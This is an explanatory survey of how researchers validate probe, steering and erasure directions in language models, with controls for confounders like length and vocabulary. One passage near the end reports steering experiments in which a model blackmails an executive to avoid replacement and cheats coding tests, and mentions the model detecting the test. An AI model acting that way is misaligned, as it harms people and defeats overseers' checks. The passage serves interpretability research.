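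Word statistics are thus enough to explain the result. The models could still represent something more about closeness, because neighbouring concepts in mathematics share a lot of vocabulary, and regressing out the words would also remove much of a genuine representation.

The vectors did not clearly reflect inclusion. If they did, texts about fields should score higher on "ring" than on an unrelated structure at the same distance. This happened in 49–55% of comparisons, depending on the model and layer, against 50% by chance. The uncertainty is large (the 95% interval for the 7-billion-parameter model is 43% to 66%), so a modest effect is still possible.

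Texts about fields should also score higher on "ring" than texts about rings score on "field". This held for 54–59% of pairs, and the intervals again included chance. However, the measure could hardly have detected the direction of inclusion. The numerator of $r$, $v_c\cdot v_{c'}$, is the same in both orders, so the two ratios can differ only in their denominators, which are roughly the squared lengths of the two vectors. The test would therefore succeed only if more general concepts had shorter vectors, and there is no obvious reason why they should.

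Gangloff applied the same regression to 360 chains of reasoning that the two main models wrote while solving problems. The vectors' AUROC for detecting which techniques a chain used was 0.74–0.80, about the same as for word statistics. After the regression, and among problems from the same area of mathematics, it fell to 0.41–0.50. Even when a chain never named induction, word statistics could detect it from phrases such as "base case". Such phrases are part of doing an induction, so removing word statistics probably removes some of the concept here.

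#### Membership

Gangloff then tested whether the vectors show which objects are instances of a structure. The difficult cases are near misses, such as $S_3$, the group of rearrangements of three objects, when the structure is an abelian group. In an abelian group, the order in which one combines two elements doesn't matter. This is true of the integers under addition but not of $S_3$.

The concept vectors ranked instances above non-instances with AUROCs of 0.44–0.67, compared with 0.61–0.64 for word statistics. Texts about $S_3$ scored higher on "abelian group" than texts about the integers. Gangloff attributes this to texts about $S_3$ tending to discuss commutativity, since $S_3$ is the standard first example of a non-abelian group. The vector seems to measure what a text is about, and "$\mathbb{Z}$ is a field" and "$\mathbb{Z}$ is not a field" are equally about fields.

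The vectors did not use all the information in the models' activations. Gangloff trained a linear probe on the activations to tell whether statements of the form "x is a c" or "x is not a c" were true, and tested it on structures absent from its training data. It separated true statements from near misses with an AUROC of about 0.85 in the smaller model and 0.98 in the larger one. A probe on word counts scored 0.20, which means it usually ranked near misses above true statements. But word counts don't measure how probable a statement is, so the activation probe may still partly track probability.

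A difference in means could also do much better when Gangloff calculated it from different inputs. The "question direction" is calculated from activations at the object's name in questions such as "Is $S_3$ an abelian group?" It is the average activation for objects that are instances of the structure minus the average for objects that are not. The "statement direction" is calculated the same way from activations at the last token of "x is a c". Gangloff excluded the object being scored from both calculations.

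| Model and test | Original vector | Statement direction | Question direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, texts about objects | 0.48–0.61 | 0.55–0.67 | 0.85–0.89 |
| 7B, questions | 0.45–0.49 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.87 |
| 32B, texts about objects | 0.54–0.59 | 0.55–0.76 | 0.73–0.89 |
| 32B, statements | 0.45–0.67 | 0.80–0.91 | 0.66–0.73 |
| 32B, questions | 0.44–0.52 | 0.60–0.70 | 0.82–0.89 |

This is good evidence that the original vector failed because of its texts, token position and comparison set, rather than because a difference in means can't capture membership. But the new directions may not track the exact definitions. On texts about objects, neither direction got more than two of six minimal contrasts right, such as the integers against $S_3$ for "abelian group". They may separate broad kinds of object, such as number systems and groups of rearrangements, which would give a high AUROC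 without distinguishing these close cases.

#### Steering

Steering with the original vectors had weak effects. Gangloff added the vector for a general concept while the two main models continued texts about a more specific one, with strength $\alpha$ defined as the length of the added vector relative to a typical activation. The text's score on the concept followed the steering only in a narrow range of $\alpha$, from about 0.15 to 0.55 in the larger model and from 0.24 or 0.36 to 0.55 in the smaller one. At higher strengths the text became incoherent.

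Within the window, the smaller model named the general concept slightly more often, from 0.51 times per 100 words to 0.73 at the highest strength. A second language model compared steered and unsteered texts and did not rate the steered ones as more about the concept.

On prompts unrelated to the concepts, such as "How many seconds are in a week?", steering raised the text's score by 0.21 standard deviations, and the judge again detected no difference. Adding one real sentence about the concept, without naming it, raised the score by only 0.15, but the judge clearly detected it. The judge was therefore sensitive enough to detect content about the concept, so steering must have raised the score by changing something other than such content.

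Gangloff built vectors for emotions in a similar way, and they promoted the emotions' names much more strongly than the vectors for mathematical concepts promoted theirs. In the larger model, adding an emotion vector typically placed the name among the 20–40 tokens whose probability rose most. For mathematical concepts, the typical rank was in the thousands or tens of thousands. Gangloff suggests a plausible but untested explanation: an emotion affects the tone of most words in a text, whereas the next word in a mathematical text is often a connective that has little to do with the concept.

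### Changing one word

A more direct control changes the concept in a text, keeps everything else fixed, and checks whether the probe's answer changes too. Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, did this for vision-language models, which process both images and text. They wrote captions from annotated images and edited either a colour or a spatial relation, so that "A cup is on a table" became "A cup is beneath a table". The probe trained only on original captions. Their score is

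$$\mathrm{EICS} = \Pr\left[f(h(\tilde x)) = \tilde y\right] - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}$$

where $\tilde x$ is the edited caption, $\tilde y$ its new label, $f$ the probe and $|\mathcal{C}|$ the number of possible labels. A probe that tracks the concept should give the new label, while one that relies on the rest of the caption should keep the old one. A score of 0 is chance.

The main experiments used the text half of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and took the activation at the end of the caption. There were 12 colours and 16 spatial relations. Adding chance back to the scores gives the share of edited captions that received the new label:

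| Concept | Input to the probe | Correct on originals | New label after edit | EICS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | CLIP activation | 65% | 40% | +0.312 |
| Colour | Word counts | 66% | 42% | +0.332 |
| Spatial relation | CLIP activation | 24% | 13% | +0.070 |
| Spatial relation | Word counts | 63% | 43% | +0.372 |

For colour, CLIP's activation did about as well as word counts. For spatial relations it did far worse, even though the caption contains the relation word. The probe also did badly on the original captions, so the score is low mostly because the information is hard to read at that position, not because the probe confidently follows a confounder. At the tokens of the relation word, EICS was +0.930, almost the maximum.

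Part of the loss came from caption length, since most captions had five sentences. With only the edited sentence as input, CLIP's score for spatial relations rose to +0.487, but word counts reached +0.938. CLIP therefore still lost about half of the information that word counts preserved.

A high EICS rules out complete reliance on the rest of the caption, but a keyword detector can also score high, as the word counts did. To test for more than keywords, Garg and Shani swapped the two objects, turning "cat on mat" into "mat on cat". Both versions have the same word counts. A new probe distinguished the originals from the swapped versions 57.4% of the time, and even this may be partly because the original order is usually more plausible.

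Testing a politeness direction requires two kinds of edits. If the direction tracks politeness, making a request ruder without changing its length should lower the score, and adding a neutral sentence should leave it unchanged. Comparing the two changes in score shows how much it depends on politeness and how much on length. The edited texts also need checking, because language models often make changes beyond those requested.

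### Tracing the inputs to a probe

Researchers can also look at which parts of the network's computation produce a score. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) approximated parts of Gemma-2-2B with a large set of features, few of which are active at once, and traced how these features contributed to four difference-in-means directions.

Several of the features looked like artefacts. One appeared in the graphs of 71 prompts labelled as reasoning and in none labelled as memory, but it was active on choices such as "formal or casual". It probably responds to the comparison questions in the benchmark that supplied the reasoning examples. The toxicity score depended largely on two features in the first layer that respond to slurs and insults. The training data paired each toxic sentence with a polite version on the same topic, which controls for topic but leaves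 the offensive words as the main difference.

For sentiment, the most informative feature responded almost equally to positive and negative film reviews, so Palit and colleagues suggest that it detects the type of text. Such a feature can do little to separate the two labels, because it adds nearly the same amount to the scores of positive and negative reviews. It could still cause errors if someone applied a fixed threshold to another type of text.

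This method can suggest confounders that nobody had thought of. But it relies on people describing the features correctly from examples, so any confounder it suggests needs to be tested with edited or newly collected data.

### Choosing controls

The table also includes four controls from earlier sections:

| Control | If the direction tracks the concept | If it tracks an artefact | What it leaves open |
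|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels or control task | Random labels give a low score | The same | All confounders |
| Untrained network | Training helps a lot | Artefacts based on words survive random weights | Artefacts that only trained networks represent |
| Surface baseline | The probe usually does better | The baseline often comes close | Confounders that the baseline detects poorly |
| Regressing out word statistics | Some signal usually remains | Nothing remains if the artefact is vocabulary | Other confounders, and loss of part of the concept |
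| Minimal edits | The score follows only edits to the concept | The score follows edits to the artefact | Keyword detection and side effects of the edits |
| Tracing inputs | Features match the concept | Features mark format or particular words | Whether the descriptions are right |
| Crossed design | The score follows the concept in every combination | The score follows the confounder | Confounders that the design does not cross |
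| Anti-correlated test set | AUROC stays high | AUROC falls below 0.5 | How much each property contributes |
| Held-out sources | Accuracy carries over | Accuracy falls | Artefacts that the sources share |
| Within-class correlation | Scores follow degrees of the concept | Scores show little or no correct order | Other properties that come in degrees |

With a crossed design, one can also test each direction on the other properties' labels. A probe for tense, for instance, should score at chance on sentiment. Mueller and colleagues ran this test on their generated sentences and found the expected pattern.

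A sensible order starts with the cheapest checks and uses their results to design the later ones:

1. Train surface baselines before running the network. If length or word counts nearly determine the labels, collect better data first.
2. Shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer.
3. Test the direction on sources that contributed nothing to it. If accuracy falls, compare the sources and trace the probe's inputs to find likely confounders.
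4. Vary each likely confounder independently of the concept, with a crossed design where possible and minimal edits otherwise. An anti-correlated test set is a cheaper alternative when only a few examples are available. This step provides the most direct evidence about what the direction tracks.
5. If the score is supposed to measure degrees, check the correlation with human ratings within each label.
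6. Use untrained networks and regression on word statistics if the claim is that the network computes something beyond the words. A direction can be a useful measure of politeness even if vocabulary would have done as well.

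## What steering and erasure can show

The controls in the previous section test what a direction tracks, mostly without changing the network's activations. Researchers can also change the activations during a run and observe the output. If adding a politeness direction makes a model's replies politer and removing it makes them ruder, many researchers would take this as confirmation that the direction is the model's representation of politeness.

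If intervening on a direction changes the politeness of a model's replies, the output depends on that direction, at least when someone moves activations along it. A high AUROC can't show this, because a probe can succeed with information that no later layer uses. Even so, a direction that affects politeness may not represent it.

### Why an effect doesn't settle the meaning

In the dataset where polite requests are longer than rude ones, the difference in means might contain only length. In that case, adding it makes replies longer. Longer replies have more room for greetings and thanks, so people may well rate them as more polite. Subtracting it makes replies curt, and people rate those as ruder. The direction passes both halves of the test even though it doesn't represent politeness.

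A direction that tracks politeness perfectly can also fail the test. Let $P$ measure how polite the output is, and let $g$ be its gradient, the list of how much $P$ changes when each number in the activation increases slightly. For a small steering strength $\alpha$,

$$P(h+\alpha v) - P(h) \approx \alpha\, g\cdot v$$

The direction $v$ depends only on how activations differ between polite and rude text, while $g$ depends on what later layers do with the activation. In the toy example at the start, $v$ was (3, 1). If $g$ were (1, −4), then $g\cdot v$ would be −1, and adding the direction would make replies ruder even though it separates polite requests from rude ones. If $g\cdot v$ were 0, steering would have no effect at low strengths. The weak steering that Gangloff found for mathematical concepts is therefore not much evidence about what those vectors track.

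### Directions that suppress what they detect

Reversed effects are common in attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention module. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) studied these heads in Olmo 3 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B, and tested each model on truthfulness, refusal, wealth-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction) and myopia (preferring immediate rewards).

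For each head, they computed a difference in means between answers that show the concept and answers that don't. They kept the heads whose directions detected the concept well, usually with an AUROC of at least 0.85. They then steered each head separately at more than 40 strengths and measured how strongly the model favoured the concept's answer to multiple-choice questions. One direction for wealth-seeking in Qwen had an AUROC of 0.97, but adding more of it made the model favour wealth-seeking answers less.

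The main experiment can't show how often this happens, because it deliberately selected three inverted and three regular directions for each combination of model and concept. A full count for Gemma is more informative. It covers every direction that passed the AUROC threshold, added up over the five concepts, and includes effects that were nearly monotonic and changed the score by at least 0.1:

| Where the direction was added | Directions tested | Suppressed the concept | Promoted the concept |
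|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 529 | 85 | 95 |
| Whole layers | 91 | 4 | 13 |

Two thirds of the attention-head directions had no clear effect, and almost half of the rest had the wrong sign. Wrong signs were a much smaller problem in whole layers, where most of the directions in earlier sections come from. Nine whole-layer directions with the right sign changed the score by 0.3 or more, but none with the wrong sign did. These counts are from one model, so the rates may differ in others.

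The inversion seems to be systematic. Adding an inverted direction lowered later heads' scores on their own directions for the same concept, even before the model produced any output. Torop and colleagues used this effect to decide which directions to flip in a method that steers many heads at once, and flipping them improved results in 27 of 30 experiments. It is unclear why the heads behave this way, but some may detect a concept so that later layers can counteract it.

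The average effect of steering can also hide opposite effects on individual inputs. Torop and colleagues cite earlier work in which steering had the intended effect on most inputs but the opposite effect on 3–50% of them, depending on the model, dataset and layer.

### Detection and steering across 500 concepts

AxBench, the benchmark Xenos and colleagues used for their topic experiment, compares the two abilities on a larger scale. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) used it to test 500 concepts at four layers across two Gemma-2 models. To measure steering, they added each direction while the model answered ordinary instructions. A second language model rated the answers from 0 to 2 for use of the concept, relevance and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that gets 0 on any of them gets 0 overall.

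| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature with the highest AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Autoencoder feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The difference in means and the linear probe detected concepts equally well, but the difference in means steered more than twice as well. This fits the earlier point that a probe's weights are a rule for reading an activation rather than a displacement between two groups. The comparison is even cleaner in the two rows for sparse autoencoders, where choosing a feature by its AUROC improved detection by 0.22 but made steering slightly worse.

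The detection scores are probably too high for all the methods. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples, whereas the Gemma model wrote most of the negative ones, so a direction could separate them by tracking the writer. Wu and colleagues added harder negatives to the test data, in which GPT-4o-mini used a related word in a different sense. A direction that tracked only the writer would get those wrong. Even so, detection using word counts scored 0.914, which Wu and colleagues attribute to statistical biases in generated text. A direction that had learned GPT-4o-mini's style would detect many positive examples, but steering with it wouldn't add the concept to an answer. This may explain part of the gap between detection and steering.

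### Erasing a direction

To remove a direction $v$ of length 1, a researcher subtracts each activation's component along it:

$$\bar h = h - (v\cdot h)\,v$$

After erasure, every activation has a projection score of 0 on $v$, and its components perpendicular to $v$ are unchanged. If the model stops being polite, the removed component contributed to its politeness. But when $v$ contains a confounder, erasure can remove information that predicts the dataset label while leaving the concept in the activations.

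The earlier model of politeness and length shows how. When the labels matched length every time and politeness 90% of the time, the direction was $1.6u + 2w$. Erasing it leaves only the perpendicular direction, $2u - 1.6w$. Leaving out noise, requests have these scores along it:

| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Rude | −3.6 | −0.4 |

Every polite request still scores above every rude one. But the dataset labels all long requests polite, when only 90% of them are actually polite and 10% are rude. Their average score is therefore $0.9 \times 0.4 - 0.1 \times 3.6 = 0$. The average for the short requests is also 0. A researcher who recomputed the difference in means from the same labels would find no difference and might conclude that politeness was gone.

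More thorough erasure methods were developed mostly to remove attributes such as gender from the data that a classifier sees. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) reviews them. INLP trains a linear classifier, projects out its weights, and repeats this with new classifiers. R-LACE searches for a projection after which even the best linear classifier fails. LEACE calculates its projection with a formula and guarantees that no linear classifier can recover the label, but nonlinear classifiers often still can. The later layers of a network are nonlinear too, so a behaviour that survives linear erasure may still depend on the concept.

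Nonlinear erasure removes more of a concept but often removes useful information too. Some of this loss is unavoidable. If most of the nurses in a dataset are women, occupation carries information about gender, and no method can remove all the information about gender while keeping all the information about occupation. Simai and colleagues prove that their method can, in principle, remove a concept completely and keep all other information, but their proof assumes that the concept is independent of everything else. In their simulations, small departures from independence caused small losses.

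The reasoning direction and the other directions in earlier sections come from data in which concepts are far from independent. We should therefore expect erasing one of them to damage other abilities too, so a fall in performance isn't specific evidence about the named concept.

### Side effects on inputs without the concept

If an image contains no necktie, erasing a necktie direction should change nothing. Zaigrajew and colleagues turned this into a test in SwordBench. They compared a classifier's accuracy before and after erasure, using only inputs that lack the concept:

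$$\text{collateral damage} = \mathrm{Acc}(h) - \mathrm{Acc}(\bar h)$$

On CelebA, the classifier had to predict whether a person was labelled male, and the researchers erased directions for the 39 other attributes one at a time. With the image network DINOv2, erasing the difference in means changed accuracy by an average of 15.3 percentage points, while erasing the direction given by a linear classifier's weights changed it by 0.02 points. Many CelebA attributes, such as wearing a necktie, occur mostly with one sex, so the mean differences probably contained much of the information the classifier needed.

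The AUROC did not predict this damage. Weighting each number in the activation by how well it separates the labels gave the same AUROC as the difference in means (0.83) but caused only 0.62 points of damage.

Low damage doesn't prove that a direction is specific, though, because a direction the classifier ignores causes no damage. One variant in the benchmark changed accuracy by only 0.01 points, but its directions for different attributes were almost identical, so it can hardly have isolated any single attribute.

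A second test checks whether erasure removes what it should. The researchers overlaid text watermarks that lowered a classifier's accuracy, then erased the watermark direction. In two combinations of watermark and image class, erasing the linear classifier's direction left 39% and 69% of the lost accuracy unrecovered, compared with 11% and 19% for the difference in means. This experiment used a different network, SigLIP, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Still, it suggests that erasing the linear classifier's direction may do little collateral damage partly because it removes less of the concept.

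A confounder can help detection while harming editing. In *ConceptBasis*, Zhou and Gerych (2026) labelled images for 256 visual concepts and compared ordinary mean directions with directions from a regression on all the concepts together. The regression estimates the effect of "red" with "round" and "apple" held constant. They left the original network unchanged but trained small add-on networks, which transform its output, to keep these directions apart. The mean directions detected their concepts better, with an AUROC of 0.907 against 0.868, because they also pick up whatever tends to occur with the concept. But they typically overlapped by 0.171, compared with 0.057 for the regression directions. For directions of length 1, the overlap is how far adding one unit of the first moves the score on the second. Zhou and Gerych did not measure the results of any edits, and their regression can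 hold constant only labelled concepts.

### Swapping one component between sentences

Adding a large multiple of a direction can push activations far outside their normal range. A gentler test replaces an activation's component along the direction with the component from another sentence. Fabien, a researcher at the auditing organisation SaferAI, described this test for gender in a post on the Alignment Forum. Let $h_A$ be the activation for "but her favorite color is" and $h_B$ the activation for "but his favorite color is". The network runs on the second sentence with

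$$h = h_B + (v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B)\,v$$

If the direction captures gender, the output should now match the output for the first sentence.

In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, directions from ordinary probes did badly on this test. A direction that R-LACE found using English sentences did well, and also worked to some extent on French ones. Fabien got slightly better results by using gradient descent to find the direction that made the swap work best.

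Even a perfect result would not show that the direction contains only gender, because the test does not penalize swapping other things as well. Fabien therefore ran the same interventions on sentences about American politics and about true and false facts, which the interventions should not affect. The test also needs pairs of sentences that differ only in the concept, which are much harder to write for politeness than for gender. Success on short sentences also may not extend to other behaviour. Fabien later added that removing the gender direction did not consistently reduce bias on benchmarks designed to measure it.

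### Emotion vectors

Perhaps the best evidence for steering as validation comes from Anthropic. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, built directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5:

1. The model wrote 1,200 one-paragraph stories per emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics, in which a character experiences that emotion.
2. The researchers averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token onwards, and then over all the stories for an emotion.
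3. They subtracted the average across emotions.
4. They ran the model on emotionally neutral text, found the main directions along which those activations varied, and removed them from the emotion vectors.

Using the same topics for every emotion controls for topic, and the last step reduces confounders that also vary in neutral text. That step can't remove a confounder that appears only in emotional stories, and Sofroniew and colleagues say some confounders probably remain.

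Vocabulary is an obvious possible confound. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, objects that earlier studies of emotion in language models used texts with explicit emotion words, so they may have found circuits that detect a word like "devastated" rather than its meaning. One response is to remove such words from the inputs, as *Do LLMs “Feel”?* does before guiding a model to express different emotions. That study attributes any remaining difference in activations to the emotion mechanism alone, but this claim is too strong because the guidance still differs between emotions.

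Sofroniew and colleagues instead tested their finished vectors on prompts that imply an emotion without naming it, such as a message about a daughter's first steps, and the matching vectors activated. They also took a prompt about a painkiller dose and changed only the number. In later layers, the score for "terrified" was higher for a dangerous dose than for a safe one, whereas a keyword detector would score both prompts the same.

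The steering results were large. In one test, the model reads company emails and learns that it will soon be replaced, and that the executive responsible is having an affair. In another, it has to write code that passes tests with an unrealistic speed limit, and can cheat by exploiting a pattern in the test inputs. The researchers steered at a strength of 0.05, relative to the usual length of an activation:

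| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the coding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Add "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Subtract "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Add "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Subtract "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The blackmail test used an earlier version of the model because the final version detected the test too often. Across seven coding tasks, the cheating rate rose from about 5% to about 70% as the steering strength along the "desperate" direction increased from −0.1 to +0.1.

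This is more convincing than a typical steering result for several reasons. The behaviours are very different from the short stories that produced the vectors. General disruption can't explain the table, because adding and subtracting the same vector had opposite effects. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so pleasantness alone doesn't explain the results. Adding "desperate" also increased cheating without clear signs of emotion in the text, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on the model first writing emotional words.

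Whether "desperate" is the right name is less certain. Stories about desperate people probably contain deadlines, threats and drastic acts as well as the feeling itself. The output tokens the vector favours most include "urgent" and "bankrupt". A vector for being under pressure, or for doing something drastic, might produce the same table. Stories about people who stay calm under a deadline, and about people who despair but do nothing, would help to separate these possibilities.

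A second experiment is more open to a simple explanation. The researchers had the model choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the size of the effect correlated at 0.85 with how well the emotion's score had predicted preferences without steering. Detection and steering therefore agreed closely, unlike in AxBench. But the main dimension along which the emotion vectors differ correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of pleasantness, so a single direction for pleasantness could explain much of the result without 35 separate emotions.

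Sofroniew and colleagues also rejected one of their own probes because they suspected that it had learned quirks of its training dialogues. They had trained it to identify a speaker's emotion even when the speaker hides it, and it was right 39–83% of the time on held-out dialogues, against about 7% by chance. But the ordinary documents on which it responded most strongly had little emotional content.

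### Controls for an intervention

**Random directions.** Any large enough change to the activations will affect the output somehow. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves in a simplified model that steering with a difference in means increases prediction error roughly in proportion to the square of the steering strength when that strength is low, and it reports the same pattern in real language models. Researchers should repeat the experiment with random directions of the same norm. If the concept direction has a much larger effect, the size of the change isn't the explanation. This test is easy to pass because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to anything the network uses, so a direction that tracks text length would pass it too.

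If length is the suspected confounder for a politeness direction, a better comparison is a length direction, built from long and short requests that are equally polite. If adding it at the same strength makes replies seem just as polite, the original result is not evidence that the first direction tracks politeness. One can also remove the length direction from the politeness direction and steer with what remains. Xenos and colleagues improved steering in a similar way, by subtracting a known topic component.

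**Targets where concept and confounder conflict.** Suppose a model has to choose between a short polite reply and a long rude one. If the steering direction is $1.6u + 2w$ and later layers respond equally to $u$ and $w$, each unit of steering adds −0.4 to the polite reply's score and +0.4 to the rude reply's. Steering "towards politeness" would then favour rudeness, much as Yu and colleagues' correctness vector favoured wrong answers when the model already preferred them. The same vector would appear to work if the polite reply were also the longer one.

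Most of these studies use a language model to rate the output, and its mistakes can look like effects of steering. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered a small Gemma model towards "evil", the measured presence of evil rose, dipped and then rose again. The early rise occurred because the judge counted outputs with words like "cold" and "sad" as evil. Giving the judge a new prompt with examples of related words that should not count removed most of that rise.

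They describe this as the judge's error, but under the original prompt any word linked to the concept was enough. Using several judges wouldn't necessarily reveal such a problem, because they could all follow the same bad instruction. People should rate a sample of outputs without knowing which were steered, and the sample should cover every steering strength. Here the errors were concentrated at low strengths, so a check at high strengths alone would have missed them.

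The measured effect of steering also depends on which behaviour the judge counts. In the blackmail test, strongly subtracting the "calm" direction often led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company. This didn't count as blackmail, so the measured rate could fall without the behaviour getting any better.

Even a careful judge needs to look for the concept itself, not just its subject matter. At very high steering strengths, Taimeskhanov and colleagues' direction for "lying" favoured words such as "absurd", "thieves" and "truth". A text can contain all of these words about dishonesty without containing a lie, so a judge of lying has to check whether the statements are false.
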